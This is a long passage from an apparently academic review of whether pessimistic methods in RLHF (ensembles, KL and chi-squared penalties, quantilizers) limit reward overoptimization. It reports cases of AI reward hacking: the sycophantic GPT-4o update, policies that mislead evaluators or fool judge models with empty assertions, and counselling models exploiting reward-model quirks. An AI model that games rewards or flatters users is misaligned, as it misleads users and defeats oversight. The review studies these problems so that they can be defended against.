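In APPS, the code truncated roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect this token limit encouraged dense code, which would also have been harder for evaluators to read.

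They corrected one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the learned reward and the true reward rose together. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50 percent.

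This result shows that the original training setup was a poor model of competent RLHF, but it does not isolate the cause. Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept their other changes but again shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the learned reward no longer rose while the true reward fell. Cutting the passages explains why the policy learned so little about the task. It cannot by itself explain the overoptimization in the original run, because the new model or the new prompting was enough to remove the overoptimization. Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and did not test those two changes separately.

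They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows the false positive rate after the corrections. A policy that is right 72 percent of the time still gives many wrong answers, and these may or may not have become more persuasive.

A December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from the original team. They defend shortening the passages because popular training software commonly does so and, they say, many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. They still describe the effect as unintended but accept that where to draw that line is debatable. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier studies behind this design had other aids for checking an argument. They add that the original paper never mentions these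 choices, though one of its appendix tables lists the reward models' inputs without the passage.

The reply makes QuALITY more reasonable as an experiment about missing information, but weaker as one about ordinary RLHF. The evaluators who gave the final verdicts had the passage and the reward model did not, so it could not have matched their judgments no matter how many it was trained on. This gap created part of the pressure to sound right, and it is closer to approximation error than to evaluator error.

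The critique does not undermine the human verdicts. People with the passage in front of them approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained, so optimizing against a reward that cannot check facts can produce errors that people also miss. But the study no longer gives a good estimate of the size of this effect in a well-run system. APPS is the stronger half of the evidence, since most of its prompts were complete and its reward resembled the way evaluators tested programs. Chandna and colleagues themselves wrote in the December version that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the APPS effect. However, the APPS result rests on only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

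Chandna and colleagues accept that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems. But the feedback in those cases came from ordinary users rather than hired annotators, and they consider that difference important.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and noted that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the new reward and other changes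 had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This was evaluator error, because the users' ratings rewarded something that OpenAI did not want, and more ratings from the same buttons would have confirmed the preference. OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release either. The new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

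The case is mainly evidence of a preference that raters held. Unlike the fault in a program that passes every test its evaluator thinks of, flattery is visible to the person who receives it, and many users complained within days. Some of the harm could still have been hidden from the people giving feedback, since a user who enjoys hearing that a plan is sound may not know it is bad. A thumbs-up does not show whether the user wanted the praise or believed it.

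## Whether pessimism can detect or limit evaluator error

Pessimism could protect against evaluator error by detecting it, lowering the scores of responses that raters have misjudged, or by limiting the damage from undetected errors. The critics' main premise is that caution about sparse data gives no protection when raters are confidently wrong. They are mostly right about detection, but limiting damage works differently and needs a separate test.

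### A confident mistake

In the earlier example, raters had compared response A 100 times and response B only once, and the cautious score favoured A. Raters have also compared a third response, C, 100 times, and they like it because they all miss a serious error in it. The last column gives the assumed true reward for each response.

| Response | Comparisons | Estimate | Cautious score | True reward |
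|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 100 | 1.4 | 1.3 | −1.0 |

The greedy rule picks B and gets a true reward of 0.2, while the pessimistic rule picks C and gets −1, so pessimism makes the outcome worse. A stronger penalty would not help, because A and C have the same number of comparisons and lose the same amount at any value of λ. More ratings would not help either, because after 10,000 comparisons C's penalty would be only 0.01 and its cautious score would rise to 1.39.

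Pessimism does not generally favor responses like C. If raters had compared C only once, its cautious score would be 0.4, and the pessimistic rule would pick A. The penalty depends on how often raters have judged a response, and that number doesn't show whether they judged it correctly.

Optimizing against the worst plausible reward function has the same weakness. The objective of Liu and colleagues is limited to reward functions that fit the comparisons reasonably well, which excludes a function that gives C its true value, because it would conflict with most of C's 100 comparisons. Developers could widen the set of plausible functions to allow for mistaken raters. But if they make the same allowance for every response, every score falls by the same amount and C still beats A. To lower C's score relative to A's, they would need to know which responses are likely to fool people.

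### What agreement between judges can show

Because developers can't count comparisons for most of a language model's responses, they often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. Several reward models or AI judges score each response, and a wide spread of scores indicates uncertainty. A cautious rule might subtract the standard deviation from the average score, or use the lowest score. Such a rule would catch evaluator error if the reward models or judges disagreed about the responses that fool raters.

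Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot identify an error that all the judges share. For a given prompt, they write each score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + judge's fixed offset + judge's error on this response

If an adjustment averages zero over the possible responses, we can add it to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error without changing any of the scores. The same scores can therefore come from different true qualities.

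Suppose three judges give a persuasive proof 9, 8 and 10, and give a plain proof 5, 4 and 6. The proofs may really be worth 9 and 5, or they may be worth 5 and 9, with every judge overrating the persuasive proof and underrating the plain one by about 4 points. The judges' scores are the same in both cases, with the same small disagreement, so no calculation that uses only those scores can show which proof is better. Finding out requires either an assumption about how the judges err or some outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key. Afrin and Shihab call such evidence an anchor.

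Adding more judges has limited value for a related reason. If each of J judges has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

Var = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Averaging the scores of five judges, each with a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, gives a variance of 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, compared with 0.2 if the judges were uncorrelated. As the number of judges J grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches the correlation ρ, so the variance never falls below 0.5. Five of these judges reduce the variance about as much as 1.7 independent judges would, and a thousand reduce it slightly less than two would.

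If the judges have the same fixed offset, their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their average, is σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J. For the five judges this is 0.4. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08, while the variance of the error in the average rises to 0.92. A penalty based on disagreement therefore weakens as the judges' errors become more correlated, which is also when their average is least reliable.

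Optimization makes the remaining error matter more. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the response with the highest average score out of K is overrated by at most about √(2 × Var × log K), apart from fixed offsets. With K = 1,000, this limit is 3.7 for a single judge, 2.9 for the five correlated judges and 2.6 for an unlimited number of them.

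Real judges appear to be at least this correlated. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, a panel of four was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be higher, because they measured the panel's errors against another learned judge, the anchor, and random errors in the anchor look exactly like an error that the whole panel shares. Two anchors with independent errors would remove this distortion. But the rank correlation they found between two held-out judges from different model families was 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so good anchors are hardest to find for tasks without an answer key.

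They also tested cautious ways of combining scores. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave 12 correct answers. Ranking answers by the lowest score any judge gave them, or by the average minus an uncertainty penalty, gave 13 each, while a perfect selector would have found 44. The test is weak because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3 percent of them right, but the results give no sign that penalizing disagreement improves much on a plain average.

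### Failures that whole ensembles share

The clearest early evidence of shared failure comes from older and much smaller models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models, each with a different random seed and therefore a different sample of text. They fine-tuned reward models from each and combined them in ensembles of five.

The ensembles reduced overoptimization. In a summarization task with best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models above the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for the average single model. Reward models with different pretraining also disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, so disagreement reveals some errors. But penalizing disagreement added little. The plain average of the ensemble's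 scores was usually the best method or close to it, and subtracting the standard deviation was slightly better only for smaller reward models on one task.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for errors that all five reward models made together, and found five:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists.
- Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained on people's preferences between summaries.
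- The same summaries copied about twice as much from the source text.
- Summaries became shorter when the policy was trained for factual accuracy.
- These shorter summaries also left out more of the numbers.

The lists made up about 8 percent of the answers that raters preferred and about 8 percent of those they rejected, so the reward models probably did not learn their bias toward lists from the raters' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that policies move to responses far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Shared errors therefore include some estimation error as well as evaluator error. More ratings could correct that estimation error, but disagreement among the models would not show developers where to collect them. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty measures that account for a response's distance from the training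 data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) reports a case closer to pure evaluator error. A 4-billion-parameter language model was trained on grade-school mathematics by prompting an evaluator model to judge whether each answer was correct. The reward was the log-probability of the evaluator answering "Yes". Because training optimized this verdict directly, without fitting a reward model to predict it, R_train and R_human were the same. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost matching a run that used the true answers. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had started to replace reasoning with repetitions of its final answer or assertions that its conclusion was the only logical one, and the evaluator gave these responses high scores.

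Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators: the policy itself and three other language models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. They found that the policy had learned patterns of argument that most of the evaluators endorsed. They did not try penalizing disagreement or using the lowest score. Either method might have delayed this particular collapse, since not all of the evaluators endorsed those patterns.

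Outside evidence worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10 percent of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with only 1 percent it declined slightly. Empty assertions no longer reliably earned a reward, because the evaluator could detect wrong answers on some prompts. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that identifying a shared error requires more than the judges' own scores. The experiment also suggests that a small amount of outside evidence can help a lot, at least in a subject where correct answers exist and one kind of trick earns the reward on every problem.

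### Limiting the damage from undetected errors

Defenders can reply that developers do not need to recognize an error to limit its effect. The bound that links a reward model's error to the coverage coefficient C(π) also applies to overstatement, R_train − R*:

average overstatement under π ≤ √C(π) × ε

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. The average overstatement under π equals the average, over those responses, of each response's probability ratio times its error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root-mean-square ratio, √C(π), times ε. Huang and colleagues use the inequality to analyse inference-time pessimism. The derivation does not depend on what causes the error.

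The total ε is at most the sum of a part from estimation error and a part from evaluator error:

average overstatement under π ≤ √C(π) × (ε_estimation + ε_evaluator)

More comparisons from the same evaluators reduce the first part but not the second. Suppose each part is 0.1 and C is 4. The limit on overstatement is then √4 × 0.2 = 0.4, and unlimited data would reduce it to 0.2. Reducing it further requires either better labels, which shrink the second part, or a policy closer to the reference policy, which lowers the multiplier. With unlimited data, reducing C from 4 to 2 would lower the limit to about 0.14.

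The same argument shows when the true reward must have improved. Subtracting 1 from each probability ratio gives the change in overstatement relative to the reference policy, which is at most √(C − 1) × ε. If the learned reward has risen by more than this, the true reward has risen too. With ε = 0.2, the learned reward must rise by more than 0.2 to guarantee this when C is 2, and by more than 0.6 when C is 10.

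This is a real answer to the critics, because it protects against evaluator error without detecting it. But a developer needs to know ε to use the numbers, and measuring ε requires trustworthy verdicts on a sample of the reference policy's responses. The inequality also assumes that evaluators make the same error on a response whichever policy produced it. That holds if they judge each response on its own, but not if a policy's good record makes them less careful.

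### A rare falsehood

A root-mean-square error can be small even if a few errors are very large. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain persuasive falsehood once in 10,000 responses, and evaluators overrate it by 10 points. If there are no other errors, ε is √(0.0001 × 10²) = 0.1, which looks harmless on a ten-point scale. But the probability that a sample of 10,000 responses contains the falsehood is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. Best-of-10,000 returns the falsehood whenever it appears, because it has the highest learned reward.

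The table compares several methods, assuming that every other response has a learned and true reward of 0.

| Method | Chance of returning the falsehood | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Best-of-10,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 69% | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 1 | 0.11% | 0.011 |

The inequality holds here, but it allows a large overstatement. For best-of-10,000, C is about 4,000, so the limit on overstatement is about 63 × 0.1 = 6.3, which matches the actual average overstatement. A small typical error therefore does not guarantee a small overstatement for a policy that has moved far from the reference policy.

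The chi-squared penalty does much better than the KL penalty here, for the same reason as with thin data. It lets a response become at most about 11 times as probable, compared with up to 22,000 times under the KL penalty. Neither method has any information about which response is false.

For the same reason, the chi-squared penalty also suppresses rare responses that deserve their high scores. If the rare response were truly worth 10 points, the penalty would still allow it only 0.11 percent of the time, while best-of-10,000 would return it in 63 percent of cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a related objection to weaker optimization in general, arguing that uniform limits on an agent's planning and execution would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure.

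Audits of the reference policy may also miss such errors. If experts checked 1,000 of its responses, they would have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the falsehood. If they didn't see it, they would measure ε as zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, makes a similar point about the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which something exploits the gap between a measure and the real goal. This form is hard to observe at low levels of optimization, because a system's own optimization produces adversaries only once it is powerful enough.

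Distance limits lose most of their value if the falsehood is common. If the reference policy produced it 5 percent of the time, the chi-squared penalty in the table, with its 11-fold limit, would still let its probability rise to about 52 percent.

### Quantilizers and a safe starting point

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which predates RLHF for language models, makes this dependence on the starting policy explicit. Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes a flawed measure of success. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by estimated value and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

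This selection can make an action at most 1/q times as probable as before. If some actions have a hidden cost that is never negative, then

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost of the trusted distribution

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore incurs at most 10 times the original cost, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times, according to the summary of Taylor's results in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). This limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or which actions incur it. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost gets a higher estimated value.

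For large, rare errors, this guarantee is stronger than the one from Cauchy-Schwarz. The falsehood contributes an average error of 10/10,000 = 0.001 under the reference policy, so it can contribute at most 0.01 under a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Knowing only that C is 10 would give a limit of √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32. The quantilizer's limit is tighter because it bounds the probability ratio of every response, while C bounds only an average of the ratios.

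Some methods for language models have a similar limit. Best-of-n makes a response at most n times as probable, because the chance that it appears among n samples is at most n times its original probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. With scores from 0 to 10 and λ = 1, the chi-squared penalty makes a response at most 11 times as probable. This version of the defenders' reply requires a reference policy whose average hidden harm is low, but it doesn't depend on measuring a typical error.

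*Embedded Agency* uses a heap of apples to illustrate the condition. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, choosing one at random is very likely safe, even without inspecting any. The essay then asks where trusted distributions come from. For a language model, the obvious candidate is the reference policy, which is trained on human writing and examples of good answers. The theorem does not guarantee that a reference policy is safe, and whether it is safe enough depends on the task. For example, a model that seldom writes deceptive code meets the condition better than one that regularly invents evidence.

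Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the quantilizer's guarantee also requires a limit on how far the learned reward can understate the true reward. Without that limit, a trusted distribution might look acceptable on average only because large hidden benefits offset equally large hidden costs, and a quantilizer could keep the costs and lose the benefits. Carey proves that if neither understatement nor overstatement has a limit, only imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee. If only overstatement has a limit, either imitation or maximization of the learned reward gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Raters who miss the value of unusual but excellent work could cause large understatements.

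In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks (driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot and playing video pinball), agents that maximized a flawed reward earned a high score but performed badly by the true standard. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations outperformed these agents in all three tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave them a guarantee. Carey notes that trained quantilizers only approximate the ideal one, and that they learn from a sample of demonstrations instead of the full distribution.

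Repetition also weakens the guarantee, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes two separate decisions, a harmful combination of choices can become 100 times as probable as under the reference policy. After ten decisions, the factor can reach ten billion. Training in rounds carries the same risk if developers use the policy from each round as the reference policy for the next. Five rounds that each allow a tenfold increase permit a 100,000-fold increase overall, so the limit has to apply to the distance from the original policy.

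### Which forms of pessimism survive

Disagreement between reward models is useful against estimation errors that differ from one model to another, and it helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. But agreement between models doesn't show that the raters were right, because models trained on the same mistaken verdicts can learn the same mistake. Penalties based on the number of comparisons also fail against evaluator error, because each additional mistaken verdict makes the penalty smaller.

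The objection applies only partly to distance-based pessimism, which limits the harm from evaluator errors that are rare under the reference policy. For this to work, the limit on distance from that policy must be strict enough and apply across all rounds of training. The chi-squared penalty and small values of n in best-of-n can provide such a limit, while the usual KL penalty may not. Developers also lose some of the rare responses that are excellent.

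Keeping a policy close to the reference policy still does not guard against response C. C appears in 100 comparisons, so if the reference policy supplied the rated responses in the usual way, it probably produces C often. A policy can then favour C without moving far from the reference policy. Avoiding C would take evaluators who can see what is wrong with it.

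## Which error dominates in measured overoptimization

How much a response like C matters depends on how often such responses cause overoptimization. Defenders of pessimism think they seldom do, and that estimation error causes most of the overoptimization seen in practice. Their first evidence came from gold-reward experiments, where overoptimization appears even though the design rules out evaluator error.

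### What gold-reward experiments can show

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 of these pairs. More data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. One would expect this if the reward models lacked information.

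Larger reward models also did better with the same number of comparisons. A larger model may learn more from the same data, or it may be able to represent the gold model's judgments more closely. In the second case the improvement comes from lower approximation error, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the whole gap is due to estimation error.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much fresh labels would help. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each one, the final gold score would be βd log k higher than with a single round, provided that the coefficients stay the same and the distances can be added together. Four rounds would add about 1.4βd. They did not test this in an experiment. The calculation also assumes a gold model that labels correctly in every round, whereas people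 who miss an error in the first round may miss it again in the fourth.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested pessimism with a similar design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of their reward models had 44 million. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels, because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time.

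In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles ended about 30 percent above the average single reward model, and about 75 percent above it when the labels were noisy. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, while the plain average did overoptimize with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to avoid overoptimization. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. These results favour penalizing disagreement more clearly than the later results of Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that a plain average did about as well.

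The flipped labels add noise to the experiment but not evaluator error. Each label has the same 25 percent chance of being wrong, whatever the response contains, so the mistakes average out. If annotators with this error rate judged the same pair independently, the majority would be right 84 percent of the time with three annotators and 97 percent of the time with eleven. A majority vote would not help if all eleven overlooked the same division by zero. To imitate this kind of shared error, Coste and colleagues would have had to flip labels according to some feature of the response, for example by always rewarding confident mistakes.

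The gold model in both experiments also grades the result, so R_human equals R* by construction, and any error the gold model makes counts as a correct judgment of quality. The gold model of Coste and colleagues was a reward model fitted to human preferences. If it overrated lists, a policy that wrote more lists would have counted as better. The experiments show that errors in learning from evaluators are enough to produce the whole rise and fall in quality, but they leave out evaluator error, so they cannot show that learning errors are larger.

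### How much quality pessimism recovers

If estimation error causes most of the lost quality, a pessimistic method should recover most of it without new ratings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Its method, PET, further trains an ordinary reward model to give low scores, relative to a reference policy's responses, to the responses that best-of-64 would select using that model. The model must also continue to fit the original comparisons, so scores fall mainly where lower scores are consistent with those comparisons.

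Xu and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter policies against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the policy's summary.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Distance (KL) | Win rate without penalty | Distance (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
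| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the ordinary reward model cut the policy's win rate from 25.6 percent to 7.2 percent. The pessimistic reward model prevented this collapse, although the policy still moved very far from its starting point. This is good evidence for the defenders. PET uses no new labels and must still fit the old ones, so it can do little to correct mistakes that raters made consistently. The errors behind the collapse must therefore have been mostly ones that the comparisons did not rule out. Raters shown the collapsed policy's summaries would probably have rejected them, as the judge model did, which would make these estimation errors.

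But developers normally train with a KL penalty, and the ordinary reward model with one already reached 40.2 percent, 0.6 points below PET. Xu and colleagues also tested two of the methods with theoretical guarantees. Chi-squared preference optimization reached 39.2 percent and DPO with an added imitation loss reached 34.0, compared with 38.8 for DPO alone. On this task, pessimism prevented a severe failure that the standard KL penalty also prevented, and it added little further improvement.

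PET did much better in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. It scored 98.3 percent, compared with 91.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO. The model that labelled the training comparisons also scored the results, so this was another gold-reward experiment. PET's larger gain over standard methods came in the task without evaluator error, but with only two tasks that could be a coincidence.

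Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism by checking whether the chosen answers were correct. They sampled up to 512 solutions to each problem from a 3-billion-parameter language model and used a reward model to choose among them. Their method, "caution", adds a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the network predicts badly, because the response is then unlike those the network learned from. They trained the network only on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, but also tested the method on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and on BIG-Bench Hard, which has difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy at the best sample size, then at 512 samples.

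| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and beat the reward model even at the reward model's best sample size, which a developer would not know in advance. Yu and colleagues note that an earlier method, inference-time pessimism, kept quality from falling but had trouble beating a well-tuned best-of-n. They blame its conservatism, since it limits all unusual responses equally.

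On the two harder benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response. Using the reward model's scores made results worse, and subtracting a penalty from them undid only part of the damage. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the penalized scores still lost 7.5 points between its best sample size and a sample size of 512.

Yu and colleagues checked answers against a key, so their gains are gains in true reward, whichever error caused the loss. But relying on the key also makes it hard to tell which error that was. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, Raymond does half as much as Sarah, and the question is how much Raymond's and David's amounts differ. The correct answer is 100 pounds, but one solution halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. The reward model ranked this solution first out of 1,000,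 and caution moved it to 996th. Nobody showed the solution to raters, so we don't know whether they would have caught the mistake, as a careful rater would, or missed it, as a hurried one might.

The penalty did not detect the slip either. Yu and colleagues think the penalty rose because the final answer was not in the required format. A solution with the same slip and the right format could have kept its high rank.

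### How well uncertainty tracks error

A pessimistic method can avoid an error only if its measure of uncertainty is high where the error occurs. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from a single pretrained language model, giving each member a different randomly initialized final layer and a different sample of the data. In one test, they used disagreement among the members to choose 4,096 comparisons of summaries as training data. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on a random selection.

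To find out why, they trained one model on all the human feedback and used it in place of the raters, so they could calculate exactly how wrong the ensemble was about each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, which means that disagreement accounted for at most about 13 percent (0.36 squared) of the variation in how the errors ranked. The ensemble was often confident about comparisons it got wrong. Because the same model supplied both the labels and the correct answers, this was estimation error, which disagreement ought to reveal.

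Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles with separate pretraining did better, which supports this explanation. Yet the ensembles of Coste and colleagues reduced overoptimization considerably even though their members also shared pretraining. The results may differ because Gleave and Irving tested whether the ensemble could rank errors across existing summaries, whereas disagreement only needs to reveal the most extreme overestimates when a policy picks the best of 12,500 responses.

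Later work has also tried to replace ensembles. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate that needs less memory and computation than an ensemble and that developers can add to any trained reward model. Yu and colleagues use a prediction network instead, and in their tests its performance depended heavily on its design. Accuracy at 512 samples was 81.0 percent when the network predicted the reward model's features, but at most 74.9 percent when it predicted those of a randomly initialized model. A more powerful network predicted the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues explain that it had also learned to predict the features of unusual responses, so its errors no longer distinguished those responses from typical ones.

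These tests show whether a method is useful, but they do not repeat Gleave and Irving's measurement. A method can improve the average choice even when its uncertainty estimate misses most individual errors.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Evidence from human raters bears more directly on the defenders' claim, since it can show whether reward models favour things that people do not. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

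On average, having more of a feature correlated +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked what the models rewarded. Disagreement was greatest for vagueness and jargon, where the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models had apparently turned this slight tendency into a strong preference for jargon. This fits the defenders' account, because jargon often occurs alongside other qualities in ordinary data, and a reward model needs well-placed comparisons to separate their effects.

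Supplying such comparisons helped only partly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took response pairs without a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner. Averaged over the five features, disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for lists. Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect reward model, because the pairs differ mainly in style and the majority vote of three people is a noisy measure.

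The +0.36 and −0.12 also measure estimation error only approximately. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited their own raters, whose tastes may have differed from those of the people who produced the training data, and pairs that isolate one feature make that feature easier to notice.

Comparing reward models with human raters can miss errors that both share, and list formatting may be an example. When only one of two responses had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, and the reward models and the new raters mostly agreed about lists. If lists often make answers look better organized than they are, the annotators, reward models and new raters all make the same error, and their disagreement is still small. The study also tested reward models on fixed pairs, so it identifies weaknesses that a policy could exploit but doesn't show that any policy does.

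### Training against psychologists' preferences

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked a recent policy as it exploited such weaknesses. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned from about 30,000 preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. They measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6.

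The learned reward rose throughout training. The MindEval score climbed to 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of the run. In a parallel experiment with short stories, quality fell from 58.9 to 56.0 out of 100. These declines are small compared with the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw without a KL penalty.

Much of the decline was in style. MindEval's score averages five criteria, and the one for natural, unformulaic communication fell by 0.77 points, which accounts for about half of the total decline. Clinical accuracy fell by 0.12. By the end, about 60 percent of replies to held-out conversations began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

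Baldo and colleagues had a language model look for such exploits during training and describe them. They did not ask psychologists whether they would have noticed the exploits, but we can guess from the descriptions.

| Exploit | Would a rater notice it in a single response? |
|---|---|
| Several questions in one turn | Yes |
| Long, unrequested explanations of why a technique works | Yes, though some raters might approve |
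| Crediting patients with insights they have not expressed | Probably, with clinical training |
| Opening with "Okay" | Yes, but it looks harmless |
| "Galactic" in almost every story | No, only after reading many stories |

If the psychologists would have marked down a reply with several questions, its high score was an estimation error, and this seems likely for many of the counselling exploits. Repetition counts as evaluator error, because a rater who sees only one reply at a time lacks the information to object to "Okay", so R_human stays high. This is easy to fix, since anyone who reads twenty replies in a row will notice the repetition, but subtle harm to a patient would be harder to find.

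Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs of replies from the training run to the original data. Both replies in a pair responded to the same conversation, but one had no known exploit and the other had at least one. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, quality again rose and then fell while the learned reward kept climbing, and most of the exploits were new.

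This counts against the idea that developers can patch a reward model once and then optimize freely. It is weaker evidence about what more expert judgments would achieve, because psychologists did not label the new pairs. The preferred reply in each pair had to be free of listed exploits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new labels kept any other errors in the old scores. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 percent. The experiment also tested only one repair, while defenders of fresh feedback usually have repeated rounds in mind.

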